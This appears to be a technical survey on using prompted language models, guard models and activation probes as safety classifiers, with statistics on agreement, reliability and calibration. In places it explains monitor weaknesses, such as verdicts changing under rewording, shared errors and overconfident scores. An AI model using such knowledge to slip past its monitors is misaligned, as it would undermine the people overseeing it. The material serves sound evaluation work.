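# Reliability and calibration of prompted general-purpose models as safety classifiers

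## Prompted models and trained classifiers as safety monitors

A safety classifier is a program that reads text entering or leaving an AI system and decides whether the text breaks a policy, a written definition of what counts as unsafe. Companies that run chatbots, social platforms and coding agents use them to block dangerous requests, withhold harmful answers or pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Developers used to build safety classifiers by training a small model on thousands of labelled examples. Now they can also give the policy and the text to a large language model, the kind of general-purpose system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask it whether the text breaks the policy.

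Prompted models and trained classifiers both take text and return "safe" or "unsafe", and they should be compared on dependability as well as accuracy. People who study human raters, such as examiners marking essays or doctors reading scans, have long measured the two separately, and their methods also apply to machines that rate text.

A safety monitor may judge a user's request, a model's answer or a record of what an AI agent has done. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced with the chipmaker NVIDIA, distinguishes input guards, which screen requests before they reach the main model, from output guards, which screen the model's answers. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as separate tasks, since a harmless request can get a harmful answer. In one of its examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in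 America and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo, which is a crime. For agents, the monitor judges actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, "auto mode" in Claude Code, a programming agent, sends each tool call, such as a command or file operation, through a classifier meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

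### One message, two classifiers

A prompted generalist is a general-purpose language model that classifies content from an instruction alone, with no training for that task. *Content moderation*, Anthropic's guide for developers, shows how to build one. The developer's program assembles a prompt that contains a comment, such as the test case "It is a great time to invest in gold!", asks whether it warrants moderation, and lists twelve category names from "Child Exploitation" to "Violent Crimes". The model returns a short structured record with a true-or-false field for a violation, a list of the categories violated and an optional explanation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes a similar template that adds sample inputs and outputs to steer the model.

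The model lets the gold comment through when the prompt gives only the category names. "Specialized Advice" is on the list, but the prompt doesn't define it, so the model has to rely on its general training for the meaning. When Anthropic adds a definition under which financial advice includes guidance on investments, the same model flags the comment as a violation, without any retraining. A prompted general-purpose model therefore judges harm by the wording of the prompt and, where that wording leaves gaps, by what it learned in general training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) defines a prompted classifier as a pair of one prompt and one language model. By that definition, running an old prompt on a new model creates a new classifier.

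A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples to classify content as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is one. Its template, given in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, contains a list of fourteen categories coded S1 to S14, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message from the user or the agent. Given the gold comment, the model would answer either "safe" or "unsafe", with "unsafe" followed by a second line of category codes, such as S6 for specialised advice. The model gives no explanation, but its output does provide a usable score. The first token (a word or piece of a word) has to be one of two, and Inan and colleagues use the probability that the model assigns to it as the score.

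A guard model's input looks like an ordinary prompt, but the model has already been fine-tuned on labelled examples. For the original Llama Guard, Meta's in-house red team, specialists in provoking harmful output, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses under a taxonomy of six categories, and the developers fine-tuned a small Llama model on three quarters of them. The model learns from these labels what counts as "criminal planning", including in borderline cases that the written description doesn't mention. Later guard models use far more data and fewer human judgements. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, in which several general-purpose Qwen models supplied labels by vote. Qwen3Guard can also classify content as "controversial", rather than safe or unsafe. To find controversial cases, the team trained strict and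 lenient versions of the classifier by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, then marked the items on which the versions disagreed. A guard model's strictness therefore depends partly on a training ratio that isn't written in any policy.

The two designs overlap somewhat. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to follow the category list in its prompt by deleting the violated category from some training examples and changing their labels to "safe". A developer can therefore edit the list and hope that the verdicts change to match. By contrast, the template that Artificial Analysis reprints for WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains no categories. It contains only three questions: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the assistant's response is a refusal and whether that response is harmful.

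### Policy-following classifiers and probes

Rules differ from one product to the next. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, give the examples of a recruitment chatbot that must prohibit discrimination in hiring and a financial adviser that must enforce regulatory disclaimers. No training set will anticipate every such rule. A policy-following classifier meets the difficulty with fine-tuning of another kind, which teaches the model to apply whatever written policy it receives at the time of use. Li and colleagues state the task formally. Given a policy P = {p₁, …, p_K} of K written rules and a piece of content x, the classifier computes

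f(P, x) = (y, P*)

where y is "safe" or "unsafe" and P* is the set of rules that x violates, empty when x is safe. In an older classifier P is missing from the input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes the same point about the company's own earlier products: such a classifier never sees the policy and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common.

The model that OpenAI released with that announcement, gpt-oss-safeguard, is a classifier that takes a policy and some content and returns a verdict with its written reasoning. OpenAI trained the internal tool behind it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts on policy-labelling tasks. UC San Diego's documentation gives a small example, with a one-line policy (a request is a violation if it asks for credentials or secret keys) and the request "Send me the production API key." The policy permits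 two answers, a 0 with no category or a 1 with the category "secrets". A developer can send the same text to a general-purpose model that lacks this training, so the two designs can differ only in training. The teen-safety policies that OpenAI publishes as ready-made prompts are intended for both gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models.

A probe does away with the written policy and with the written answer. While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe multiplies the activations hⱼ at each of n tokens by a fitted set of weights w, averages the results and squeezes the average into a score between 0 and 1:

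score = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ + b )

Here b is a fitted constant and σ is the logistic function. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

More elaborate probes keep track of what came earlier. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one with about 350,000 trainable parameters for a model from their company, Reflection AI. It scores every token of a user's request and of the agent's subsequent work, so it can raise an alert partway through an action. Like a guard model, it learns what counts as harmful from labels, but here another language model wrote them. That model split each record of an agent's work into chunks and answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026),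 in *LLM Safety From Within*, instead run a general model over the text only to classify it. They train a small classifier on activations from its internal layers, whereas a guard model would use only the last layer to write out its verdict.

### Counting errors

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 70 of them are harmful. That is a prevalence of 7%, roughly the figure that Artificial Analysis gives for ToxicChat, a public test set of messages that people typed into a demonstration chatbot. An imaginary classifier produces these results:

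| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 56 | 14 (misses) | 70 |
| Harmless | 93 (false alarms) | 837 | 930 |
| Total | 149 | 851 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier fails to flag, here 14 of 70, or 20%. Recall is the complement, 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 93 of 930, or 10%. Some papers instead report the complement, specificity, which is 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 56 of 149, or about 38%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.51 here. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89%. Safety researchers rarely rely on accuracy because a classifier that never flags anything would score 93%.

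Precision and F1 depend heavily on prevalence. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and prevalence π,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

A classifier that catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has a precision of 89% and an F1 of 0.84 on a test set that is half harmful. On live traffic in which one message in a thousand is harmful, the same classifier's precision falls below 1%, and it raises more than a hundred flags for each harmful message it catches. An F1 score from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many flags in deployment will be worth a reviewer's time.

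### Consistency, calibration and robustness

These rates don't measure consistency, which means giving the same verdict on the same item when nothing relevant has changed. Verdicts can vary between runs because a language model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency for AI agents by running each task several times, taking the share p of runs that succeed, and averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks. The formula works equally well for a classifier, with p as the share of runs that flag an item. Ten identical verdicts out of ten give 1, a nine-to-one split gives 0.64 and an even split gives 0. To compare two sets of verdicts, researchers more often use kappa, which corrects agreement for the amount expected by chance.

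A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the mismatch in one number. Calibration matters most when a system acts on the confidence, such as by sending the least certain cases to a human.

Robustness to rephrasing concerns changes of wording that preserve meaning, such as Rabanser and colleagues' example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". With a safety classifier, someone might reword either the content being judged or the instruction. Rabanser and colleagues score robustness as accuracy after rewording divided by accuracy before, capped at 1. For a classifier, that ratio can hide changed verdicts. If rewording corrects ten wrong verdicts and makes ten correct ones wrong, the ratio is 1 even though twenty verdicts have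 changed. A stricter definition is more useful here, under which a classifier is robust if rewording changes its verdicts no more often than repeating the original words would.

Three toy classifiers, each enforcing the rule against requests for secret keys, show that the properties can come apart:

- The first flags every message containing "API key" and always reports 99% confidence, though it is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly consistent. A request for "the secret token for the live system" slips past, so it is not robust, and its confidence is far too high.
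- The second looks for the same phrase but then draws lots, flagging nine in ten messages that contain it and one in ten that do not. Its developer has measured how often each kind of verdict is right and has programmed it to report that figure. It is calibrated, but neither consistent nor robust.
- The third recognises a request for secrets in any wording. It flags 70% of such requests at random, along with 30% of everything else, and reports 99% confidence. Wording makes no difference to it, so it is robust, yet it contradicts itself from run to run and its confidence is wrong.

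In the third case, an experimenter who rewords a prompt once and counts the changed verdicts will mistake run-to-run noise for an effect of the wording, unless they also repeat the original prompt. A classifier can also be consistent, robust and calibrated but still useless. If 7% of messages are harmful, a classifier that passes every message with 93% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its verdicts never change between runs or wordings, but it misses every harmful message.

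### Choosing between a prompt and a trained model

The advantage of prompting is speed. Anthropic's change to the gold example required adding only one definition, and a developer can make such a change in minutes without labelled examples. A conventional classifier needs thousands of curated examples and must be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI recommends the policy-following design when a harm is new or still evolving, or when a developer has too few samples to train on.

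Trained classifiers usually cost less to run and respond faster than prompted models. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, attributes developers' move from prompted models to fine-tuned specialists to cost, latency and the need for strict adherence to policy. The cost gap depends heavily on which general-purpose model is used. For a platform with a billion 100-character posts a month, Anthropic estimates $3,610 with its small Claude Haiku 5.5 and $180,500 with the larger Claude Opus 5. Both estimates count only the posts as input. A post of that length is about 29 tokens, so sending a 300-token instruction with each one would multiply the input more than elevenfold, though a developer can reduce this by sending one instruction with a batch of posts. Many companies combine designs. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in sensitive domains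 such as biology, then applies its slower policy-reasoning model to that content.

A guard model's weights also stay fixed until somebody retrains it. This benefit comes from holding the weights, not from training. A developer who downloads an open-weight general-purpose model and freezes both model and prompt has an equally fixed classifier, while one who uses a model through a vendor's service depends on the vendor to keep it unchanged. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about an AI system holds only for the exact configuration tested, and that any change of prompt, policy or model calls for retesting whatever it affects. By that standard, the five-minute edit takes more work than it seems to. The new prompt needs no labels to run, but its miss rate and false-alarm rate remain unknown until someone tests it on labelled cases.

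## Measuring agreement between raters

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to compute but can be misread, because raters can agree often by chance. Suppose two classifiers each flag 5% of messages at random, independently of each other. On average, both will flag 0.25% of the messages and both will pass 90.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%. A useful measure of agreement must give this pair a low score.

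### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the usual correction in 1960. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of the statistician Kilem Gwet's handbook on the subject, takes the reader through it. Let rater A flag a share p_A of the items and rater B a share p_B. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would flag an item with probability p_A × p_B, and both would pass it with probability (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B). The agreement expected by chance is the sum:

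pₑ = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

Call the observed agreement pₒ. The raters have achieved pₒ − pₑ beyond chance, and the most they could have achieved is 1 − pₑ. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

In a hypothetical example, each classifier labels two sets of 1,000 messages, flagging half the messages in the balanced set and 5% in the rare-harm set.

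| | Balanced set | Rare-harm set |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 475 | 25 |
| Only A flags | 25 | 25 |
| Only B flags | 25 | 25 |
| Neither flags | 475 | 925 |

The classifiers agree on 950 messages in each set, so raw agreement is 95% in both. In the balanced set, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.90. In the rare-harm set, chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47.

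### The prevalence problem

In 1990 the clinical researchers Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described a paradox in which two raters can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa because one verdict is much more common than the other. This matters for safety classifiers because most of the traffic they classify is harmless.

Not everyone thinks there is anything to fix. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that the low value is justified. A reliable rater can tell the categories apart, and when one category dominates, raters who barely discriminate will also agree most of the time. What counts is whether they agree on the rare category. Their algebra makes this concrete. Let δ be the share of items that both raters flag and ε the share that only A flags, and suppose that B alone flags the same share. Then

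κ = δ/(δ + ε) − ε/(1 − δ − ε)

When flags are rare, the second term is close to zero, leaving the share of one rater's flags that the other repeats. In the rare-harm set that share is 25 out of 50, so when A flags a message, there is a 50% chance that B does too. In the balanced set it is 95%. Kappa distinguishes these cases, which matters to anyone who cares about flags.

There is a more awkward side to the problem, which is that kappa changes with prevalence even when the raters do not. Take two copies of the imaginary classifier from the previous section, with recall r = 80% and false-alarm rate f = 10%, and suppose that they make their errors independently. If a share π of messages is harmful, each flags a share m = rπ + f(1 − π), and the definition of kappa reduces to

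κ = π(1 − π)(r − f)² / (m(1 − m))

Kappa is 0.49 when half the messages are harmful. It falls to 0.25 when 7% are harmful, although raw agreement rises from 75% to 81%, and to 0.005 when one in a thousand is harmful. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (Thompson and Walter, 1988) discusses this strong dependence on true prevalence and cautions that two raters' errors may not be independent. Two language models that learned from similar text probably share many mistakes, which would push their kappa above the value the formula gives.

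A kappa measured on one test set is a poor guide to the kappa on another with a different share of harmful items. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens) lists non-random sampling of items as one such error, because it can substantially bias the estimate. Safety researchers routinely add harmful examples to their test sets, so the kappa they report, like an F1 score, will usually be higher than the same classifiers would get on live traffic.

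Feinstein and Cicchetti also found that, for a given level of raw agreement, kappa is higher when the raters flag different shares of the items. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare two pairs of raters who each agree on 60 items in 100. Kappa is 0.13 for the pair who say yes to 60 and 70 items, and 0.26 for the pair who say yes to 60 and 30. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) shows that the pattern is general. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is lower when raters say yes at different rates. Artstein and Poesio consider this fairly reasonable. They imagine an investor who consults an optimistic analyst and a pessimistic one. The two seldom agree, but when both say "buy", the advice is more convincing than the same advice from two optimists. Similarly, it is more reassuring when a strict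 and a lenient classifier both flag a message than when two strict ones do.

### Alternatives to kappa

One proposed remedy is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at one half whatever the raters do:

PABAK = 2pₒ − 1

It is 0.90 in both sets above. But it is only raw agreement on a different scale, so it has the same problem that kappa was meant to solve. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of raters assessing street images, recommends using it only alongside kappa, because it ignores variation in prevalence and assumes that neither rater is biased.

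Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but changes the chance term. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and flip a fair coin for the rest. Chance agreement can then arise only on items where at least one rater flips a coin, and on those it happens half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the two verdicts. With q as the average share of items flagged, the estimate is 4q(1 − q), and half of that gives

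pₑ = 2q(1 − q)

The chance agreement used in AC1 is 0.5 when raters flag half the items, and it shrinks towards zero as flags become rare. In the rare-harm set it is 0.095, which makes AC1 0.94. AC1 is therefore higher in the rare-harm set than in the balanced one.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2q(1 − q) is the rate at which two independent raters would *disagree*. AC1 can therefore come close to 1 even when the raters' verdicts are unrelated. The table adds the pair that flags messages at random and a pair in which each classifier flags 50 of 1,000 messages but never the same one.

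| Pair of classifiers | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rare-harm set | 95% | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Each flags 5% by lot | 90.5% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Each flags 5%, never the same message | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Shankar and Bangdiwala work through the same case as the bottom row, with the categories swapped, and draw the opposite conclusion. They consider AC1's closeness to raw agreement an advantage, and recommend another coefficient, Bangdiwala's B, that shares it. The dispute is about what a measure of agreement is for. AC1 and B describe well how often two raters match, though raw agreement does so more simply. But if the aim is to find out whether two raters recognise the same things, a score of 0.89 for classifiers that have never flagged the same message is a serious defect. A safety monitor's purpose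 is to flag messages, so kappa is the better guide here.

Reporting more than one number is better still. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested giving agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of items both raters flag, divided by the total number of flags they raise. It is also the F1 score one classifier would get if the other's verdicts were the truth. Positive agreement is 0.95 in the balanced set and 0.50 in the rare-harm set, where negative agreement is 0.97. If a paper prints all four counts, readers can calculate any of these statistics.

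### Several raters, missing verdicts and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends to more than two by counting the pairs that agree. If three prompts classify a message and only two flag it, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the message scores 1/3. Observed agreement is the average of these scores over all messages. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all verdicts, pooled across raters.

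Pooling the raters' label frequencies treats the raters as interchangeable, whereas Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own frequencies. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when the question is whether a labelling procedure would give the same results with other raters. In practice, they say, the choice rarely makes much difference, and in one of their worked examples the coefficient is 0.7995 with pooling and 0.8013 without.

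Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two verdicts on the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between two verdicts picked at random from all items. Alpha can be calculated even when some verdicts are missing, as long as each item used has at least two. This helps when a model times out or returns an answer the program cannot read. The analyst chooses the distances. With Qwen3Guard's three verdicts, the distance between "safe" and "unsafe" could be 1, and the distance between "controversial" and either of them could be 0.5.

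Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into three categories and differ on twelve. Chance-corrected agreement is 0.80 when every disagreement counts in full, and alpha is 0.82 when six of the twelve count as half. These weights depend on the distances the analyst chooses between categories. Different distances give different alphas for the same data, and often nothing in the task shows which distances are right.

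When guard models return several category codes for one message, measuring their agreement requires a generalised form of Fleiss' kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* provides one and warns that the prevalence problem can then affect a single category without showing in the overall value. It recommends computing kappa for each category as well as overall.

### How much agreement is enough

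Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data*:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch themselves acknowledged that the cut-offs are arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. In the teaching notes *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, the statistician Martin Bland prefers Douglas Altman's variant, which calls the top band "very good", because "almost perfect" seems to him too good to be true.

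Standards are higher in some other fields. Researchers who code the content of texts have generally wanted at least 0.8, and have accepted 0.67 to 0.8 only for tentative conclusions. Klaus Krippendorff, whose work is the source of those thresholds, later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard", and a 2002 textbook concluded that only 0.90 would satisfy everybody. Artstein and Poesio, who trace this rise in standards, call choosing an adequate level "little more than a black art".

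The labels inherit all of kappa's problems. The two example sets have the same raw agreement, yet one is labelled "almost perfect" and the other "moderate". The labels also don't transfer to other coefficients. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder. On the Landis and Koch scale, the same diagnoses therefore show "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke regard pressure to switch from kappa to AC1 as a way of whitewashing deficient rating methods.

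A confidence interval is more informative than a label. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.60 for the rare-harm set and from 0.87 to 0.93 for the balanced set. The rare-harm interval is wide for a test of 1,000 messages because only 75 of them were flagged by at least one classifier, and those 75 provide nearly all the information.

### Reliability and validity

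Raters can agree with each other, with their own earlier ratings, or with a reference label treated as correct. *Intra-Rater and Inter-Rater Reliability of a Medical Record Abstraction Study* measured all three. Its raters extracted information from the medical records of childhood cancer patients, then repeated the task later. The researchers compared the raters with one another, each rater's first attempt with the second, and both attempts with the project manager's entries, which served as the gold standard.

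Self-agreement helps to interpret the other comparisons. The earlier toy classifier flags messages at random, at rates of 70% for requests for secrets and 30% for everything else. Two identical copies of it agree on only 58% of messages, and if half the messages are requests for secrets, their kappa is 0.16. Each copy's agreement with itself on repeated runs is equally low, so the low kappa reflects noise and not a difference in standards.

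High self-agreement can also make a rater look more reliable than it is. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996) shows in *The Meaning of Kappa* that naive use of kappa on repeated ratings can greatly overstate consistency. A language model set to always pick its most likely answer will repeat its ratings almost perfectly, whether or not they are correct.

Agreement between raters, or of a rater with itself, is evidence of reliability, but even perfect reliability doesn't establish validity, which means that the verdicts are correct. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong. Classifiers can also share errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages are harmful and that two classifiers both flag exactly the messages that contain the word "kill". There are 100 of these, mostly about video games and computer processes, and only 10 are harmful. The classifiers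 agree on all 1,000 messages, so their kappa is 1. But they miss 40 of the 50 harmful messages, and 90 of their 100 flags are false alarms, so the kappa between each classifier and the correct labels is only 0.07.

Disagreement between two classifiers provides more information about their accuracy than agreement does. When they give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question with a right answer, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 5% of messages, their error rates add up to at least 5%, so at least one of them is wrong on 2.5% or more. Perfect agreement is compatible with any error rate, because both classifiers could make the same mistakes.

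Agreement between classifiers is most misleading as a sign of accuracy when the classifiers have a common origin. A guard model trained on a general-purpose model's labels may well repeat that model's errors, and high agreement between the two would then be no evidence that either is right. Researchers usually test validity by comparing a classifier's output with reference labels, but the result is only as good as those labels, which often come from people who disagree with each other.

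### Generalizability theory

Kappa gives one figure for disagreement and doesn't show where the disagreement comes from. Generalizability theory, which the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits the variation in a set of scores among its sources. In an essay examination, these sources would be the essays, the examiners and the occasions on which they marked. The variation among essays is the signal, since essays differ in quality, and the rest is error.

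Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, carries the method over to language models. Items remain the thing that researchers want to measure. Models take the place of examiners, and repeated runs take the place of occasions. Prompts, meaning different wordings of the same instruction, form an additional source. For a safety classifier, the score for item *i* under prompt *p*, model *m* and run *r* is then an overall average plus an effect for each source and each combination:

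X = μ + νᵢ + νₚ + νₘ + νᵢₚ + νᵢₘ + νₚₘ + νᵢₚₘ + νᵣ

The last term, νᵣ, covers variation between runs and anything unexplained. Kishore illustrates the method with simulated data, so the results are not findings about real models. In the simulation, three models score 120 short texts from 0 to 5 under four prompts, five times per prompt, for 7,200 ratings in all.

| Source | What it would mean for a safety classifier | Share of variance |
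|---|---|---|
| Items | Some messages are more harmful than others | 67.5% |
| Prompts | Some wordings are stricter overall | 3.3% |
| Models | Some models are stricter overall | 4.8% |
| Items × prompts | Wordings rank the messages differently | 3.2% |
| Items × models | Models rank the messages differently | 9.5% |
| Prompts × models | A wording is strict only with certain models | 0.5% |
| Items × prompts × models | A ranking is peculiar to one pairing of prompt and model | 4.5% |
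| Runs and residual | The same set-up gives a different score next time | 6.7% |

The generalizability coefficient is the signal divided by signal plus error. It indicates how well a set of scores would hold up under other prompts, models and runs. Averaging over nₚ prompts, nₘ models and nᵣ runs shrinks the error to

σ²(error) = σ²ᵢₚ/nₚ + σ²ᵢₘ/nₘ + σ²ᵢₚₘ/(nₚnₘ) + σ²ᵣ/(nₚnₘnᵣ)

With one prompt, one model and one run, the signal is 1.089 and the error 0.386, which gives a coefficient of 0.74. Running the same set-up five times raises the coefficient only to 0.78, because extra runs reduce only the last term of the error. Using two prompts on each of two models raises it to 0.88 with four calls. Krippendorff's alpha between runs of a single set-up was between 0.91 and 0.94. A researcher who checked only alpha would have thought the scores excellent, because the peculiarities of a prompt or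 model repeat from run to run and so look like signal.

The coefficient of 0.74 measures how consistently the scores rank messages. A classifier that blocks everything above a fixed threshold also depends on the absolute level of its scores, so differences in overall strictness between prompts and models count as error. The dependability coefficient, which includes this error, is 0.67 for a single call.

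These results depend on two decisions. The first is what counts as another version of the same prompt. Kishore would allow changes to the order of the descriptions or the format of the answer, but treats a prompt with an added criterion as a different instrument. By that rule, a change of verdict after an edit to the policy isn't measurement error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses a broader definition and treats whole prompting strategies, such as asking the model to reason step by step, as samples from a larger family. The second decision is whether the models are a sample or the full set of interest. A company that will only ever use its present three models can count their peculiarities as signal, which raises the coefficient for four prompts and three models from 0.93 to 0.98 but limits the claim to those three models.

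In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), the object of measurement is instead the AI system under test, and a language model is the judge. If judges differ in which systems they favour, only adding judges helps, however long the test is. The paper also notes that noise can't be estimated from a design with one run per item.

The method treats the steps between scores as equal, so it suits a classifier's numerical score better than its yes-or-no verdict. For verdicts, researchers can fit a mixed model designed for categories. Estimates from a few models are also very imprecise. In Kishore's example, the 95% interval for the variance between models runs from 0.02 to more than 4. The method also measures only reliability. Kishore built a bias towards longer texts into the simulated models, and neither the generalizability coefficients nor the usual measures of agreement with human raters revealed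 it. Kishore detected it only by testing whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length.

Comparing prompted generalists with guard models requires care in choosing which sources of variation to measure. A guard model usually runs with one fixed prompt template, so it has no prompt variance. Its comparable variation comes from training, because another team with a different sample of labelled examples would have produced a somewhat different classifier. A study that compares ten wordings of a generalist's prompt with a single trained guard model therefore measures this kind of variation only for the generalist.

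## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Agreement statistics use only the verdicts, but most classifiers can also supply a number for how sure they are. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition under which that number can be taken at face value. If Ŷ is the verdict, Y the correct label and P̂ the confidence, the classifier is perfectly calibrated when

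P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

With a language model there are three ways to get P̂, and they can give quite different numbers for the same verdict.

### Three sources of confidence

Before it writes each token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits z of the allowed labels, ignore all the others and renormalise:

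p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

p(unsafe) depends only on the gap d = z_unsafe − z_safe and equals σ(d), where σ is the logistic function. The confidence in the verdict is the larger of p(unsafe) and 1 − p(unsafe), so it is never below 0.5. If several tokens can express the same verdict, *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) adds up their probabilities first.

Renormalising can produce a high confidence score even when the model gives little probability to either label. Suppose a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 2%, "safe" 1%, and other words, such as "The", the remaining 97%. Renormalising gives "unsafe" a score of 0.67, although the model would probably have begun with another word. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. Three Qwen3 models did not begin with a verdict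 on 12% to 49% of the pairs, compared with under 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. In the cases where a model did not begin with a verdict, swapping the order of the responses changed the verdict read from the first token 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the verdict in the finished answer. Guard models should have this problem less often, because they are fine-tuned to put the verdict first.

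The text before the verdict also affects the model's measured confidence in it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of factual questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The models gave the same answers an average probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of answers by confidence also changed, and AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

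A developer can instead ask the model to write its confidence as a number, usually from 0 to 100. Models use few of the available numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values when classifying film reviews, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. Small instruction-tuned models do worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that they give near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Merdjanovska and colleagues get finer values by averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, but this again requires token probabilities.

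The third way to measure confidence is to run the classifier several times and take the share of runs that give the majority verdict. With four runs and two possible verdicts, that share can only be 50%, 75% or 100%, and classification costs four times as much. If the model answers directly and tokens are sampled at their original probabilities, the share only roughly estimates the token probability that the first method gives exactly.

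Some interfaces don't provide token probabilities, so confidence can only be estimated from the number the model writes or from repeated runs. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, could read token probabilities from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini but not from the newer gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model. Merdjanovska and colleagues list Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that don't provide them. Anyone who downloads a guard model or a general-purpose model can read all its logits.

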